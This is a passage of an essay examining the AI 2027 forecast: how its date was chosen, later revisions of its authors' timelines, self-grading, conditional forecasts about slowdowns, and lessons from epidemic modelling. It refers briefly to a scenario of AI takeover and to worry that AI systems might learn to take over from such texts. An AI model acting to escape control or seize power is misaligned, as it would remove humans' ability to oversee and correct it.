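The team chose 2027 when it was Kokotajlo's median, the year by which he thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it more readable, said in *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because it was still the year Kokotajlo thought most likely, and because it "would be annoying to change". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" future.

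The most likely year can come well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, even though the forecaster thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI won't arrive then. The median is 2031, when the total first passes 50%.

Many readers missed this difference. Lifland says the title made people focus on the date more than the team expected, and some were annoyed to learn that the date wasn't the median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the foreword saying they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built.

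The problem got worse when their forecasts moved later. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted 2027 with a new date of 2034 for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported a delay of about three years. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complained that such articles had compared an old most-likely year with a new model's output, and had attributed Lifland's figures to Kokotajlo. It also published their past medians for AGI:

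| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median had moved by between two and three years since *AI 2027*, not by seven. The team is partly to blame for the confusion, because most people remember a forecast by its title. But the table is good evidence against the suspicion that they publish earlier dates than they believe in order to cause alarm. Forecasters who did that would have had little reason to announce later dates less than a year after their scenario became famous.

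In April 2026 they moved their dates earlier again, in an update subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and in August they moved them slightly earlier still.

### Grading the scenario before 2027

Because *AI 2027* contains many numbers, people can check parts of it before the date of its main prediction. For example, it predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. The best public models scored about 75% that August.

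In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had gone very roughly 65% as fast as predicted, and thought that most of the general descriptions were on track. In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90%.

In the scenario, AI passes the human level in about July 2027, 27 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 42 months and happen in autumn 2028. At 80%, it would happen in early 2028. Both calculations assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, which is doubtful when advances in AI speed up further advances.

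In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. This doesn't contradict the August grade, which measured progress on all the scenario's predictions rather than just AI's contribution to the pace of research. Still, the project chose the measures and graded its own work, so an outside grader using the same measures each time would be more convincing.

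If *AI 2027* had persuaded companies to put more staff on automating AI research, its predictions would also have scored better as a result.

### The bus driver

Sun asked Kokotajlo about self-fulfilling prophecy. He wasn't very worried that AI systems would read *AI 2027* during training and learn to take over. He said a company whose systems were that easy to corrupt would be in serious trouble anyway. But he had two other worries, which he said kept him up at night "a bit". AI companies might put *AI 2027* in their pitches to investors, raise more money and go faster. They might also use it to justify cutting corners on safety, by pointing to China or to a less careful competitor.

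He defended *AI 2027* by arguing that companies that want to go faster will find some justification with or without it, so it makes little difference to their behaviour. He also argued that the public needs to know where AI is heading in order to change course, and compared silence to refusing to mention a cliff in case the bus driver hits the accelerator.

These defences seem to conflict. If *AI 2027* is too weak to change what companies do, it may also be too weak to save anyone. The defences can both be right if the scenario influences some audiences more than others. AI executives already knew most of the arguments, while many voters and legislators had never heard them. This explanation works less well for investors, because many of them also know little about AI research and can provide money quickly. Kokotajlo's case would be stronger with evidence that the scenario had influenced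 officials more than investors. Vice President Vance, the best-known official to have read it, responded by worrying about China.

Some critics think the format of a forecast does more harm than the date it predicts. Sun reports the argument that *AI 2027* hides how much people can still change, and uses its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. A critic writing as titotal found errors in the timeline model and argued that it created a dangerous illusion of certainty. Lifland accepted some of the corrections, and the team changed the model, but he rejected the claim that such forecasts have little value. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI hype, dismissed the story as "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo". Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, also disagreed with its timeline but told The Independent that it started important discussions.

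The complaint about inevitability is partly unfair, since the plot depends on a vote that could go either way. But the vote comes very late in the story, and readers learn much less about what a legislator could do in 2025 than about what a committee might do in 2027.

### AI 2040 as a plan

The AI Futures Project addressed part of that complaint in its next major scenario. It had first planned to add its recommendations to *AI 2027* as another branch, but in July 2026 it published them separately as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it called "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries develop AI slowly and safely.

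Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that America makes only good choices in the story, while every other country behaves as it naturally would and sometimes tries to obstruct the plan. He hopes people will use the plan as a minimum standard, so that a politician with a different AI policy has to explain why that policy would lead to something better.

Separating the plan from the prediction is more honest than blending them. A reader who doubts that America will adopt the plan can still learn what the forecasters think would happen if it did. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan. He didn't have to change the plan itself, because he had never presented it as a prediction.

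*AI 2040* proposes a plan, but it also contains forecasts, including how China would respond and that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030. If governments adopt the plan, nobody will be able to check that date. The year in *AI 2027* is when the team thought an intelligence explosion most likely, while the year in *AI 2040* is when they want superintelligence to arrive. Someone who saw only the titles might think the team had moved its forecast 13 years later.

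### "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"

Lifland and colleagues made their November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027 conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down by much. This let them call for a pause in the same post without contradicting themselves. They also showed how much the date depended on the method, so a reader who distrusts one method can use another. One simple extrapolation gave the end of 2027, another gave mid-2028, and their full model gave early 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He advised equally against plans that need more time than that and plans that fail if AI takes longer.

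The title of the November post said that the intelligence explosion "Will Happen in 2027 After All", without the condition, and Kokotajlo left it out of his own announcement too. Someone who saw only the headline would mistake a conditional forecast for an unconditional one. The condition had also changed since August, when the team's dates assumed that AI development would go "as fast as is technically feasible". If investors ran short of money, companies would go slower than that without anyone having deliberately slowed down, so the November forecast would still apply but the August one wouldn't.

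Making a forecast conditional doesn't remove its effect on investment. The November post assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, but if it attracts money to AI, that money can still make an SAR arrive sooner. This effect is probably small for so near a date, but someone making a similar forecast for 2035 would have more reason to allow for it.

It isn't certain that the condition removes the effect of braking either, because it can mean two things. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI is on course for an SAR in 2027. If it is, governments have a 50% chance of noticing and forcing a pause, and if it isn't, they do nothing. The possible results are:

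- a 30% chance that an SAR arrives
- a 30% chance that governments force a pause
- a 40% chance that neither happens.

An SAR arrives in 30 of every 70 cases without a pause, or about 43%. If governments could never pause, it would arrive in 60% of cases. A forecaster could describe either number as the chance of an SAR "if nobody slows down", but only the 43% depends on how persuasive the warnings are. If they raised the chance of a pause from 50% to 80% when AI was on course, an SAR would arrive in only 12 of every 52 cases without a pause, or about 23%.

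Forecasters who want to separate their forecast from any slowdown it causes should therefore publish the 60% and explain that it assumes a pause is impossible. Officials deciding whether to pause also need this number, because it describes what a pause would prevent. But it would be unfair to grade the forecast only on cases where no pause happened, because an SAR would arrive in 43% of those cases and a perfectly accurate forecaster would look overconfident.

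A slowdown may make the forecast impossible to grade. It is already unclear whether Anthropic's delay from November to January counts as a substantial slowdown. A forecaster can set a rule in advance, such as cancelling the forecast if the leading companies stop training for more than three months in total and extending the deadline by the length of any shorter delay.

Unconditional forecasts can be hard to grade too. Anthropic said it expected extremely capable AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that some of the company's statements seemed to imply a probability above 50%, while others didn't. Redwood expected the prediction to be clearly false by mid-2027, but without a stated probability it is hard to judge how badly Anthropic would have missed.

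A forecaster can give readers more by adding the chance of a slowdown. Suppose the chance of an SAR by a certain date is 60% without a slowdown and 15% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. To keep the sum simple, suppose also that whether people slow down doesn't depend on how fast AI is progressing. The overall chance is then

*0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 15% = 46.5%*

An official considering a pause can use the 60% and the 15%, while someone planning a career needs the overall 46.5%. The 30% chance of a pause is the number most likely to change in response to the forecast, so anyone who publishes it has to consider again whether it will still be accurate after people react to it. Readers who disagree about the politics can replace it with their own figure and still use the 60% and the 15%.

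### What epidemic modellers do

Epidemic modellers have more experience with forecasts that people act on. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated that about 510,000 people in Great Britain would die of Covid-19 if the government did nothing and people didn't change their behaviour, which the team called unlikely. A week later the government announced a national lockdown. Far fewer people died in that first wave, and some critics treated the estimate of 510,000 as a failed prediction.

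"Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic", a 2021 paper by Philippe van Basshuysen and co-authors, argues that the Imperial model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and what ordinary people did. Such influence can make a model's predictions less accurate, but the paper argues that a model can also succeed by changing the course of the epidemic for the better.

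This second kind of success needs separate evidence. Without it, modellers could claim credit for any outcome, by saying either that many deaths confirmed the warning or that few deaths showed it had worked. The Imperial model's effect is also hard to isolate, because British officials had seen Italy's overwhelmed hospitals and many people had begun to stay at home before the lockdown.

Later in the pandemic, American modellers separated short-term forecasts from longer projections. One group collected forecasts of what would happen over the next few weeks. Another, the COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, asked several teams to project months ahead under the same stated conditions, such as high or low vaccination. Short-term forecasts leave people less time to react, and the longer projections don't have to predict policy because it is part of the scenario.

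The Hub's researchers could still grade their projections. Emily Howerton and colleagues reported in 2023 that the scenarios had stayed close to reality for an average of 22 weeks, until new variants of the virus invalidated their assumptions. They evaluated the models separately for the periods when the assumptions held, which works better than discarding a whole forecast as soon as its condition fails.

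AGI forecasters could copy much of this. They could publish unconditional forecasts of test scores and research speed for the next three months, and longer projections that assume fast development, a short delay or an international pause. When a company slowed down, they could compare its progress up to that day with their forecasts. They would have far less data than the epidemic modellers, who could compare fifty states over many months. The short-term forecasts would show whether they understood the current pace of AI, but not whether they were right about the final step to AGI.
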